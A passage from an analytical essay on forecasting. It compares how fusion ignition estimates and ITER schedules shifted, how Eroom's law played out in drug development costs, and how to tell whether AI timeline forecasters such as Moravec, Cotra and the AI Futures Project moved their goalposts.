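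The plan for the next laser, Nova, called for twenty beams of 12 kJ each and aimed at ignition. After Shiva's trouble, a review committee recommended dropping half the beams to pay for a shorter wavelength, which left Nova with about 30 kJ. In the late 1980s, Livermore estimated that ignition would take 10 MJ, more than 300 times Nova's output. From Janus to Nova, laser energy rose 150-fold while the estimated requirement rose 10,000-fold. In the formula for predicted dates, *r′* was larger than *g*, so ignition was getting further away even though laser energy was rising.

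The requirement then fell. By 1992, experiments on Nova and better computer models had led to target designs that ignited in simulations with 1 to 2 MJ. Based on those simulations, Livermore built the National Ignition Facility (NIF) for more than $3 billion and planned to attempt ignition in 2010.

The attempt failed. Around 2019, *Progress of indirect drive inertial confinement fusion in the United States* reported yields of just over 50 kJ and described closing the remaining gap as challenging. World Nuclear News' *US researchers achieve historic fusion ignition* reports that on 5 December 2022, NIF's 192 beams delivered 2.05 MJ and the pellet released 3.15 MJ. The yield had risen about sixtyfold in a few years while the laser energy changed little, so most of the improvement came from better pellets and better-controlled implosions.

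Mechanical Engineering's *Fusion Time* reports that Livermore had achieved ignition seven more times by August 2025. The best of those shots, in April 2025, released 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light, a gain of about four.

These gains are measured against only the laser light that reaches the target, but NIF draws roughly 300 MJ of electricity for each shot. Even with a laser that was 10% efficient, a plant that turned 40% of its fusion energy into electricity would need a gain of 25 just to power the laser. The gain near 100 that was estimated in 1973 for 1 MJ of laser energy remains far out of reach at twice that energy. Nuckolls wrote in 2007 of NIF targets designed to release 30 to 100 MJ, but the 2025 shot released well under 30 MJ.

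### Magnetic confinement and the triple product

A magnetically confined plasma constantly leaks heat. It can keep itself hot if fusion supplies heat as fast as it escapes. Let *n* be the density of the fuel nuclei, *T* the temperature, and *τ* the energy confinement time, which is the plasma's heat content divided by the rate at which it loses heat. Fusion heats each unit of volume at a rate of *n*²⟨*σv*⟩*E*/4, where ⟨*σv*⟩ measures how readily the nuclei react and *E* is the energy each reaction leaves in the plasma. Heat escapes at a rate of 3*nT*/*τ*. Ignoring smaller losses through radiation, the plasma sustains itself if

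*nTτ* ≥ 12*T*²/(⟨*σv*⟩*E*).

At around 150 million degrees, ⟨*σv*⟩ grows roughly as *T*², so the right-hand side barely changes with temperature and is about 3 × 10^21 kiloelectronvolt-seconds per cubic metre. The left-hand side, density times temperature times confinement time, is the triple product.

This requirement follows from nuclear physics and has not changed, so it is a good standard for judging experiments. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) uses it this way. In the 1990s Japan's JT-60U reached about 1.5 × 10^21, which is half of what ignition needs and on the order of ten thousand times what Soviet machines had achieved in the late 1960s. That record stood for more than twenty years.

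The size of the machine needed to reach the target rose because turbulence carries heat out of a plasma much faster than collisions between particles would. Heat spreads outwards roughly like a random walk, so the confinement time grows with the square of the plasma's width. If turbulence makes heat spread a hundred times as fast, the plasma has to be ten times as wide to hold its heat for as long, which makes its volume a thousand times as large. Stronger magnets can make up for some of the extra size. Still, the largest machine under construction, ITER in southern France, has a plasma chamber with an interior volume of 1,400 cubic metres.

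New discoveries have also reduced heat losses. In 1982 physicists found that a plasma with enough heating can suddenly switch to a state that holds heat much better. For decades they couldn't reliably predict how much heating the switch would take. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that a Swiss model can now reliably predict the amount.

### ITER's schedules

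Thirty-five nations are building ITER to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, though it won't generate electricity. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) gives 2018 as the original date for its first plasma, eight years after construction began. In 2016 ITER's council changed the date to 2025, nine years away, and in 2024 the project set a new starting date of 2034, ten years away. The wait grew with each revision, whereas under Platt's law it would have stayed the same.

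But the first milestone had also changed. ITER (2024) explains that the first plasma planned for 2025 would have been a brief, low-energy test with little scientific value. Under the new plan, operation starts with a more complete machine and 27 months of substantial research.

| Milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 (brief test) | 2034 (research) |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
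| Deuterium fusion | About 2035 | 2035 |
| Deuterium–tritium fusion | 2035 | 2039 |

Deuterium–tritium fusion, the last milestone, is a better guide because its definition did not change. Over eight years, its expected date slipped by four years, so the remaining wait fell from 19 years to 15.

ITER's delays have little to do with a rising physical requirement. In a presentation, Alain Becoulet of ITER blamed them on late deliveries, poor quality, issues with the regulator, Covid and "unrealistic plans". This looks like the planning fallacy. The new schedule has held up so far, and World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that workers installed the sixth of the chamber's nine sections almost six months early.

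### Whether fusion dates recede

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the old joke that fusion is always decades away against 45 texts published between 1986 and 2022. They searched academic databases for phrases such as "years away", followed up references, and recorded how far off each text put fusion, treating the first demonstration plant separately from the first commercial one. They acknowledge that the review was not systematic.

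Linear fits show the wait for a demonstration plant shrinking by 0.25 years per year and the wait for a commercial plant by 0.43. At these rates, the predicted dates would move later by about 0.75 and 0.57 years per year, somewhat more slowly than under Platt's law. But neither trend is statistically significant (*p* = 0.21 and 0.17), so the data don't rule out a constant wait.

The authors base their conclusion on curves, which fit the data better. Adding the wait for a demonstration plant, as read from their curve, to the year of the forecast shows how the predicted date changed.

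| Year of forecast | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

The projected date slipped by almost two years for every year that passed in the first decade and by one year for every year in the second, then stopped moving. The pattern looks this neat partly because it comes from a smooth, symmetrical curve fitted to scattered points.

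A bigger problem is that about a dozen of the 45 entries merely repeat the joke. A 2009 paper that quotes the old line about fusion always being fifty years away counts as a forecast of fifty years. The authors argue that people choose the version that matches their own feelings, but the number in the joke also changed over time. It is fifty in the entries from 1996 to 2011, forty in 2014 and 2015, and thirty from 2018 on. This change alone makes commercial fusion look closer. The sample also contains the 2005 and 2012 editions of the same book, which both include the claim that a plant could supply electricity within thirty years.

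Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away* notes that the lead author also works for a fusion company. Some of the most recent forecasts in the sample come from companies with an interest in early dates. The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), updated in January 2026, disputes that commercial fusion could arrive within ten to twenty years.

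Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, remembers a worse record from sixty years in the field. The reactor was ten years away when research programmes were ten years old, twenty years away after twenty years, and thirty years away after thirty. At that rate, the predicted date moves two years later for every year that passes. Laplace's rule of succession gives almost the same forecasts, so even this pattern could come from a forecaster who reasons sensibly from a run of failures.

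### The funding defence

Fusion researchers often reply that governments never funded the programs that the early dates assumed. The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) is good evidence for this. It set out five plans, each with a different level of funding, and gave dates for a demonstration reactor under four of them. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 until the reactor starts.

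| Plan | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| I. Steady research | Perhaps never | – |
| II. Moderate expansion | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Under Plan III, yearly spending would have risen from $159 million in 1976 to $755 million in 1982. At the 1976 level, spending the same total would have taken almost a century. The projected date for fusion can therefore move later even if the requirement doesn't increase.

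Congress did not provide the money. By 1990, the United States had spent about $11 billion (in 1990 dollars) on fusion since the programme began, while the 1976 plan implied about $36 billion for the whole route to a demonstration reactor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, Congress provided 40% less for 1996 than the Department of Energy had asked for and directed the department to emphasise basic science more. The 1998 date depended on the planned budget, so the lack of a reactor doesn't refute it.

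Even with the money, there might not have been a reactor by 1998, because the plan also depended on experimental results. Its timetable allowed the reactor to slip to 2004 if planners waited for more evidence before choosing the next machine in 1979. They also wrote the plan six years before physicists discovered the high-confinement state. More money might have brought that discovery sooner, but nobody could have counted on that.

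Lack of money explains much of the delay in magnetic fusion, but it can't explain why the requirement rose for laser fusion, which did get its large machine. Livermore spent billions on NIF and still reached ignition twelve years after the planned date.

### How AI differs

Moravec, like the fusion planners, had to give up his assumption of an Apollo-scale budget. Since then, however, companies have spent more on training AI than forecasters expected. One reason is that an AI system well short of human level can still earn money. A fusion reactor that doesn't produce net electricity has none to sell, so its builders depend on governments or patient investors.

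AI developers can also test their hardware estimates several times in the period that fusion researchers spend building one machine. A training run takes months, whereas Europe needed 16 years to make its five sections of ITER's plasma chamber.

The requirement for magnetic fusion is also less flexible, since no better design changes how readily deuterium and tritium react. Laser targets are more like algorithms. Better targets cut the estimated energy needed for ignition from 10 MJ to 1 or 2 MJ, and later raised the yield sixtyfold on nearly the same laser.

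By the late 1980s, the estimated laser energy needed for fusion ignition had risen much faster than the energy lasers could deliver. That trend reversed within a few years, and Livermore achieved ignition with about a fifth of the energy it had thought necessary in the late 1980s. Anyone who had concluded from the trend that ignition would never come would have been wrong.

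## Rising costs in drug development

Between 1950 and 2010, many drug research tools improved about as fast as computer chips, yet the cost of producing a new drug rose roughly a hundredfold after adjusting for inflation. This shows how something researchers need can become thousands of times cheaper without making their results any cheaper, which is one way a forecast based on the falling price of computing could fail. The rise can't show that any forecaster was biased, because drug costs are records of money spent, whereas the early figures for laser fusion and human-level AI were forecasts.

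### Eroom's law

The number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per billion dollars of industry research and development (R&D) spending, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. Over sixty years, that is 6.7 halvings, or a roughly 100-fold decline. In 2012 Jack Scannell, an analyst of drug-company shares, and three colleagues named this trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards).

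In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell explains that drug approvals stayed at 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while spending per drug kept growing.

Over the same decades, researchers' tools became far more productive. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes some examples from the 2012 paper. New methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s. The labour needed to work out a protein's structure fell a thousandfold over fifty years, and the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold after the mid-1990s.

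Drugs per billion dollars is a crude measure. It counts a Covid vaccine and a drug with marginal benefits as one approval each, and it treats approvals in the 1960s as equivalent to approvals today, which they are not. Companies also pay for a drug years before its approval, so comparing approvals with the same year's spending overstates the cost of each drug while spending is growing. But if spending grows at a steady rate, a constant lag changes the level of the ratio without changing its nine-year halving time.

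### The four proposed causes

Scannell and his colleagues proposed four causes, one of which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem. A songwriter would struggle if every new song had to be better than the Beatles and everybody could have the old records for free. New drugs similarly compete with old ones, which work as well as ever and become much cheaper when their patents expire. Generic versions often end up at about a tenth of the original price. They filled about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and fill more than 90% today. Companies therefore have little reason to look for another antidepressant or blood-pressure drug, and they move to diseases that researchers have tried and failed to treat for decades.

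Another cause is the "cautious regulator". In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress tightened the rules for approving drugs. Later scandals led to further requirements, which regulators rarely relaxed. Scannell now thinks the name puts too much blame on the regulator. He told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* (2026) that regulators probably reflect what society expects, and that few people would want to go back to 1950, when doctors treated patients as "experimental material".

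Stricter regulation and competition from generics both raise the standard a new drug has to meet. People still use the term "new drug", much as they have kept the term "human-level AI" through several definitions. Raising the standard for drugs isn't goalpost-shifting, because regulators changed the rules openly and the old drugs are good.

The remaining two causes concern how companies do research. "Throw money at it" is the habit of answering every problem with more staff and a bigger budget. Companies could afford this until about 2000 because growing profits covered the rising cost of each drug. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its R&D spending, but R&D spending is now larger than profits.

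The "basic research–brute force" bias is the tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and the rapid testing of huge numbers of compounds improve the odds that a drug will work in people. If these tools were as useful as companies believed, a larger share of the drugs that reached human trials should have succeeded. According to Lubroth's summary of the 2012 argument, success rates stayed flat for fifty years. Scannell and Bosley say drugs in trials now fail more often than in the 1970s.

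That is good evidence against the strongest claims for the new tools, but it doesn't show that they were useless. Success rates could also stay flat if the tools improved while companies moved to harder diseases. Scannell and Bosley object that this common "low-hanging fruit" explanation risks being circular, because its supporters usually judge how hard the remaining diseases are by how much it costs to develop drugs for them.

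Economists have also offered a demand-based explanation. David Ricardo observed two centuries ago that when grain prices rise, farmers cultivate poorer land, so the average yield falls even though no one has become worse at farming. Pauly and Myers (2016), in *A Ricardian-Demand Explanation for Changing Pharmaceutical R&D Productivity*, apply this to drugs and estimate that the industry has responded to demand. Cancer research may be a current example. Scannell told Lubroth that high American prices have drawn so much money into the field that many companies are pursuing the same few targets, which has arguably raised the failure rate.

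### Why a better test beats more testing

Scannell and Bosley use a model to explain how a huge gain in speed can achieve so little. A company can't try every compound in patients, so it uses cheaper tests on cells or animals to choose which ones to take further. In the model, a test's predictive validity, *ρ*, is the correlation between compounds' results in the test and their results in patients.

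Let *Y* be a compound's score on the test and *R* its true value in patients, both measured in standard deviations from the average and both following a bell curve. The company takes forward every compound that scores at least *y*, and a compound succeeds if its true value is at least *r*. The share of chosen compounds that succeed is then

P(*Y* ≥ *y* and *R* ≥ *r*) / P(*Y* ≥ *y*).

Testing more compounds lets the company be choosier. If it tests a hundred compounds for each one it wants, it can set *y* at 2.3 standard deviations, and if it tests a thousand, it can set *y* at 3.1. Ten times as much testing raises *y* by only 0.8 standard deviations because very high scores are rare.

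In this model, the average true value of the chosen compounds is *ρ* times their average score, so better tests can be compared directly with more tests.

| Compounds chosen | Average score | Average true value if *ρ* = 0.4 | Average true value if *ρ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 | 1.35 | 1.01 |
| Best 1 in 10,000 | 3.96 | 1.58 | 1.19 |
| Best 1 in 100,000 | 4.48 | 1.79 | 1.34 |

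If a company tests a hundred times as many compounds, but its test's correlation falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the compounds it chooses will be about as good as before. Scannell and Bosley found a similar effect in the share of chosen compounds that succeed. Over much of the range they examined, a change of 0.1 in the correlation mattered more than a tenfold change in the number tested, and in some cases could offset a hundredfold change. They think most people in drug research would dismiss a difference of 0.1 as noise, if they could measure it at all.

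In one of the paper's numerical cases, compounds go through four tests in a row. A tenth of the compounds would succeed in patients, and the pass mark on each test is set so that a tenth of the original compounds would reach it. If every correlation is 0.9, the company has to screen 22 compounds for each success, and 91% of the compounds that pass all four tests succeed in patients. If every correlation is 0.3, it has to screen about 739 for each success, and only 48% of those that pass succeed in patients.

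Suppose the company starts with 1,000 compounds, of which 100 would work. The good tests pass about 50 of them, including 45 that work. The poor tests pass about three, of which one or two work. To find 45 successes with the poor tests, the company would have to screen about 34,000 compounds. A machine that tested compounds 34 times as fast would therefore only make up for the poor tests, and about half of the compounds it sent on to patients would still fail. (The case exaggerates how much small differences matter, since a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 is large and the tests also agree less with one another.)

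In the model, when new drugs have to be better, *r* goes up and fewer compounds qualify, so the same tests appear to perform worse. We therefore can't determine from success rates alone how much of the decline is due to stricter standards and how much is due to the tests.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that predictive validity has declined because good tests fall out of use once they have led to good drugs. Animals with bacterial infections or high blood pressure reliably showed how drugs would work in people, so researchers used them to find excellent drugs. Those drugs became cheap generics, and companies stopped working on the diseases. The conditions that remained, such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, have tests that are widely acknowledged to be poor. The average quality of the tests in use can fall this way even if no individual test gets worse, just as the average estimate of the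 computing needed for human-level AI can rise even if nobody raises their own estimate.

Companies may also have replaced good slow tests with poor fast ones. Scannell describes how chemists developed drugs to reduce stomach acid in the early 1970s, partly by giving compounds to living animals. Each round was slow and covered very few compounds, but it let them measure acid, side effects and how the body handled the drug all at once. Later researchers often began by finding the compounds that bound most strongly to a single protein, and some of these had other flaws so serious that nobody could fix them.

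All this is a hypothesis. Nobody can give thousands of untested compounds to patients to find out how good a test is, so estimates of predictive validity are educated guesses. But the hypothesis explains why companies didn't build better tests. Once a company publishes early results in patients, its competitors can see which biological target works and pursue it without having paid for the test that found it.

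### What a new drug costs

Estimates of the cost of one approved drug have also risen, but they depend heavily on what each study counts. Companies have to recover their spending on failed drugs as well as on the approved one. Most studies also add a cost of capital, the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. At 10.5% a year, a dollar spent ten years before approval counts as $2.71, so slower trials raise the estimated cost even if the company spends no more on them.

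The longest series of estimates began with *Cost of innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Hansen and colleagues, 1991), which surveyed 12 American-owned companies about 93 drugs. *The price of innovation* (2003) and *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) continued the series with similar methods. Several recent studies based on other kinds of data gave much lower estimates.

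| Study | Drugs | Average with failures | Average with failures and cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The price of innovation* (2003) | 68, from 10 companies | $403 million | $802 million |
| DiMasi and colleagues (2016) | 106, from 10 companies | $1,395 million | $2,558 million |
| Wouters and colleagues (2020) | 63, approved 2009–2018 | – | $1,336 million |
| Sertkaya and colleagues (2024) | Drugs developed 2000–2018 | $516 million | $879 million |
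| *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics* (2025) | 38, approved in 2019 | – | $1,310 million |

(The first two rows are in 2000 and 2013 dollars, and the Sertkaya figures are in 2018 dollars.)

The estimates in the last column triple and then fall by half or more. The increase between the first two rows is mostly real. Both studies surveyed ten companies about randomly selected drugs, and the cost of capital fell from 11% to 10.5%, which would have lowered the estimate. General prices rose by about a third between 2000 and 2013, so spending per drug, including failures, grew roughly two and a half times in real terms. DiMasi and colleagues estimated that total cost grew 8.5% a year above inflation. At that rate, the cost doubles every eight and a half years, which is very close to Eroom's law, although the rate comes from company surveys rather than industry totals.

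The apparent fall after 2016 comes from the change of data and methods. Wouters and colleagues could use only drugs whose costs companies had made public. *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs*, a follow-up study, reports 63 such drugs among the 355 approved between 2009 and 2018. They are unlikely to be typical, since companies generally keep these figures private. Wouters and colleagues found a median cost of $985 million for the 63 drugs, which is well below the average because a few cost far more than the rest.

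Failures make the biggest difference to estimates of what a new drug costs. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a company spends $173 million directly on a drug that succeeds. Including failures triples this to $516 million, and the cost of capital adds another 70%. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* gives a median of $150 million for direct costs, $193 million with the cost of capital, and $708 million with failures as well. Two studies with the same trial costs could therefore give very different totals because they assume different failure rates.

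*AI Versus Eroom's Law* (2026), an essay by a biotechnology investor in The Century of Biology, mentions estimates of the cost of developing a new drug that range from $161 million to $4.54 billion, a 28-fold difference. In *R&D Costs of New Medicines* (2021), Simoens and Huys compared only estimates that included the cost of failures, converted them to 2019 prices, and found a threefold range, from $944 million to $2.826 billion. They also concluded that costs had increased over time.

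### The trend since 2010

Eroom's law stopped holding around 2010. Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has since "bumped around flat", and his earlier essay describes a modest rise. If the old trend had continued, a billion dollars in 2026 would buy less than a third as many new drugs as in 2010.

*Talking About Eroom's Law*, on tlint101's personal website, reconstructs the trend from FDA approvals and the industry association's spending figures up to 2024. It shows about 0.4 drugs per billion dollars between 2012 and 2015 and a small rise from the late 2010s. This is a weak source, but its results are consistent with Scannell's account.

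The Century of Biology says that the decline has "steadily continued", citing Scannell, but Scannell's own statement to Lubroth contradicts this. The essay's claim that approvals now hover around 50 a year, about twice the number before 2010, is better supported.

Part of the improvement comes from companies developing more drugs for rare diseases. Each of these drugs has fewer eligible patients, so the number of people helped per billion dollars may have grown less than the number of drugs. But the predictive-validity model would also predict this shift, because many rare diseases and some cancers have a simple genetic cause, so researchers can build a good test for them and find the right patients. Genetics has been much less useful for common diseases with many causes.

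Large companies' costs are still rising. The consulting firm Deloitte has estimated them every year since 2010, dividing what the biggest companies spend by the number of drugs they have in late-stage development. In Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, the cost per drug rises from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. Inflation raised American prices by nearly half over that period, so the real increase was about 50%. At that rate the cost doubles every 25 years, compared with every nine years under Eroom's law.

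The latest figure rose by 20% in one year. According to Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026), 17 of the 20 companies increased their R&D spending, while the number of late-stage drugs fell by 4.6%. The smaller number of drugs accounts for about five percentage points of the increase. One year's increase doesn't mean Eroom's law has returned, particularly since Deloitte counts drugs still in development rather than approvals. Its series also leaves out small companies, which account for about two-thirds of new first-stage trials, according to The Century of Biology. Costs could therefore hold steady across the industry while rising at the largest companies.

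### Whether computing is the scarce input

A cheaper input can save at most its own share of the cost, unless it also improves the result. The Century of Biology cites a 2024 report for the US health department that put all work before human trials at 7% of direct spending on a drug, so making that work free would cut direct spending by 7%. Choosing better drugs to try in patients could save far more, since failures triple the cost. The essay still argues that cheaper discovery is worthwhile for small companies, which usually sell a drug before the most expensive trials. Work before human trials makes up about 30% of spending up to the end of the second stage of trials.

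Deloitte's retrospective says that every edition of its report named some technology, from genomics to AI, as the possible solution, and that each took longer to improve productivity than optimists expected. This is the closest the history of drug development comes to a series of missed forecasts. But the retrospective doesn't list the dates or sizes of the predicted gains, so nobody can measure the error as they can with forecasts of human-level AI.

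In his 1976 reply to Moravec, McCarthy argued, in effect, that computing was not the scarce input in AI. If he had been right, faster computers would have helped AI as little as faster screening helped drug research, and forecasters who counted operations would have had to keep raising their estimates. Increasing an input and checking whether results improve shows whether it was scarce. In Scannell and Bosley's model, extra screening achieves very little when the test is poor. For language models, researchers found that more training compute improved performance predictably, so computing has been much closer to the limiting input in AI than screening was in drug research.

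But those improvements were in how well models predict text, which only indirectly measures whether they can do a job, much as a test on cells only indirectly measures whether a drug will cure people. Scannell worries about the same problem when companies use AI to find drugs. He told Lubroth that training AI on data from poor biological tests only increases "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

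## How to detect a shifted goalpost in a forecast

A reader with two or more dated versions of a forecast, called vintages, can check whether the forecaster changed the target or the requirement to avoid admitting a miss. The reader lists the inputs to each vintage, calculates how many years each change adds to or subtracts from the forecast date, and then asks what prompted the changes. Most of this is arithmetic, but deciding what prompted a change takes judgement, and statistical tests help only a little with that.

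### Building a table of vintages

Moravec's forecasts of 1988 and 1998 make a good first example because they have few inputs.

| | 1988 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A computer that can match the brain's abilities | The same |
| Requirement (operations per second) | 10^13 | 10^14 |
| Hardware growth | Hundredfold per decade | Doubling every year |
| Spending on the machine | $10,000 | $1,000 |
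| Algorithmic progress | Not counted | Not counted |
| Predicted date | 2020 or 2030 | The 2020s, or about 2030 |

The entries should come from documents written at the time wherever possible, because people misremember their reasons. Moravec wrote his fullest account of these changes in 2004.

Checking that forecasts share the same target takes the most care. Someone who recorded both Moravec's 2010 supercomputer and his 2040 humanlike robot as "human-level AI" would find a thirty-year slip that comes largely from comparing different machines. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in January 2026, has the same problem in its list of Daniel Kokotajlo's past forecasts. The list shows his median for AGI dropping from 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 in November 2020, but the 2030 figure comes from a remark about when the world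 would pass a "point of no return", which could come before or after AGI.

The table should also record which statistic the forecaster published. *AI 2027* set its scenario in the single most likely year, the mode. By the time it came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept the scenario in 2027 partly because it "would be annoying to change". When the project released a new model that December, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's output at median settings. They also mistook that output for Kokotajlo's view, but the website was using Eli Lifland's settings, which give later dates. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

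### Converting changes into years

The middle of Moravec's 1988 range is 2025, which was 27 years away in 1998. At his old growth rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, the date formula gives a gap of 5.4 orders of magnitude. The table below starts from these values and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Gap in 1998 (orders of magnitude) | Growth per year | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
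| None | 5.4 | 0.2 | 2025 |
| Requirement raised tenfold | 6.4 | 0.2 | 2030 |
| Budget cut tenfold | 7.4 | 0.2 | 2035 |
| Faster hardware growth | 7.4 | 0.3 | 2023 |

The higher requirement and the smaller budget each add five years to the forecast, and faster growth subtracts twelve, so the date stays about where it was.

The order of the changes affects how many years each one adds or removes, but not the final date. If the reader enters faster growth first, the date falls to 2016, and the two tenfold changes then add only about three years each. The higher requirement therefore adds between three and five years, depending on the order, and giving that range is better than picking the order that suits an argument.

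### Asking what prompted the revision

A revision looks suspicious if the only thing that has changed is that hardware passed the old requirement or the old date went by. The fact that human-level AI hasn't arrived justifies some increase, but the forecaster's earlier probabilities limit how large it should be. A forecaster who gave a 5% chance that the requirement was below today's level has little reason to raise the median tenfold when hardware reaches that level without human-level AI.

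Evidence used to change a forecast should also have surprised the forecaster. Carlsmith describes people who become much more worried about AI each time a better model comes out. He points out that this makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so much so soon, but if they had, they should have been worried already. Similarly, a forecaster who cites an impressive model as a reason for an earlier date should be able to say what the previous forecast predicted for that model.

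The reader can then compare the predicted wait before and after the requirement changed. If a forecaster said "twenty years" in 2000, and in 2020 raised the requirement just enough to say "twenty years" again, they may have chosen the new requirement to fit that wait. This is only a reason to look more closely, because a forecaster with an exponential distribution over arrival times would honestly give the same expected wait every time.

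There is strong evidence that Moravec did not shift the goalposts when he raised his requirement. In 1998 even the fastest supercomputers were about ten times too slow to meet his old figure, and AI programs ran on far slower machines, so he had no failed prediction to explain away. He also shortened the predicted wait. If he had kept it at 37 years, the date would have moved to 2035.

His budget is harder to defend. He had argued that nobody would tie up an expensive machine to imitate one person, which explains why the machine had to be cheap but not why $10,000 had become too much. At $10,000, the same calculation gives 2019 instead of 2023, a difference of only about four years. He may have chosen the new price partly because the date still looked right, but there is no direct evidence of that.

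### Cotra, 2020 to 2022

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040. If she had wanted to keep AI thirty years away, she would have moved it to 2052. Hardware hadn't reached her requirement either, since the largest training runs of early 2022 were more than eight orders of magnitude below her 2020 median estimate of the training compute needed.

Two of her changes are easy to convert into years. She assumed that hardware and algorithms would each improve by about 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. At that combined rate, correcting a starting price that was nearly ten times too high moves the date about four years earlier, or less if spending is still growing. The Chinchilla result, that training needs roughly four times as many examples, moves it two and a half years later. With only these two corrections, her median would have been 2048 or 2049.

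The remaining eight or nine years come mostly from her easier target, the shorter feedback horizons that went with it, and higher spending. This split is rough because she worked with whole probability distributions. At her growth rates, eight and a half years is equivalent to cutting the requirement a hundredfold. That is a small change in her framework, where the medians for short and long horizons were seven orders of magnitude apart, so she could have defended a much larger cut or none at all.

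Cotra has a strong case that she didn't shift the goalposts, because she said she had lowered the target and explained why. The size of her revision, ten years, is much harder to justify, because most of it came from an argument that automating AI research would be enough, and only a small part came from measurements.

### The AI Futures Project, 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project has several times changed how it sets the requirement. But it compares its forecasts using one definition of AGI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

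| Vintage | What sets the requirement | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Length of coding tasks, and an estimate of what AI lacks after passing benchmarks | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | The same, with corrections | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | A new model, using task length | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Task length, with a faster trend | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
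| August 2026 | Coding speed-up, revenue and task length | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

Kokotajlo's expected wait for AGI changed too much between forecasts to fit Platt's law. It was a little over three years in April 2025, nearly five years in January 2026, and a little over three years again in April 2026. By November, the project's forecasters gave AGI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, which was less than fourteen months away. Comparing only the two April forecasts would hide these changes and make him appear to follow Platt's law with a very short wait.

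The forecasters explained why their dates slipped in 2025. Kokotajlo was persuaded by the argument about what AI still lacks after passing benchmarks, and Lifland corrected errors in the model. Progress was also slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. None of the new dates replaced a forecast that had already failed, because 2027 hadn't come yet. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo's lower task-length requirement accounted for at most six months of his change.

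Changing the anchor in August didn't move the forecast dates much, so there is little reason to think the forecasters changed it to protect those dates. The change also addressed a weakness that critics had already pointed out.

The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that in 2027 an AI will be good enough for a company to replace all its human researchers with it. In August, Kokotajlo had put even odds on this happening before 2029, and he expected it sooner than the others did. The main new evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of that much speed-up by November.

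If the estimate is right, this kind of surprise justifies a large revision. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The 1.7 comes from taking 80% of a doubling on a log scale, and the same step from the bottom of METR's range gives only 1.2, which would be much less surprising. The result also depends on the method. The original model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027, while simply extrapolating how much faster staff say they work gives mid-2028.

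The AI Futures Project also clarified in August that its dates assume no deliberate slowdown. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none. A slowdown can only delay AI, so a date that assumes none is the same as or earlier than one that allows for it. Part of any change between an older forecast and a newer one could therefore come from a forecaster switching assumptions, though the forecasters say they hadn't thought much about the issue before.

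The condition also makes the forecast harder to refute. If 2027 ends without an automated researcher, and a government or company has slowed its AI development by then, the forecasters can say that the condition wasn't met. This could easily happen, since the November post calls for a pause. The 1976 fusion plan allowed a similar excuse, but it stated the budget for each date, so anyone could check whether Congress had provided the money. The AI Futures Project could do the same by listing the laws and company decisions that would count as a slowdown.

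There is strong evidence that the project did not shift the goalposts in 2025, and moderately good evidence that it did not in 2026. The forecasters explained each change, but the choice of a lower task length was subjective, and the new condition is legitimate only if they apply it the same way after 2027 as they would now.

### Do past revisions predict later ones?

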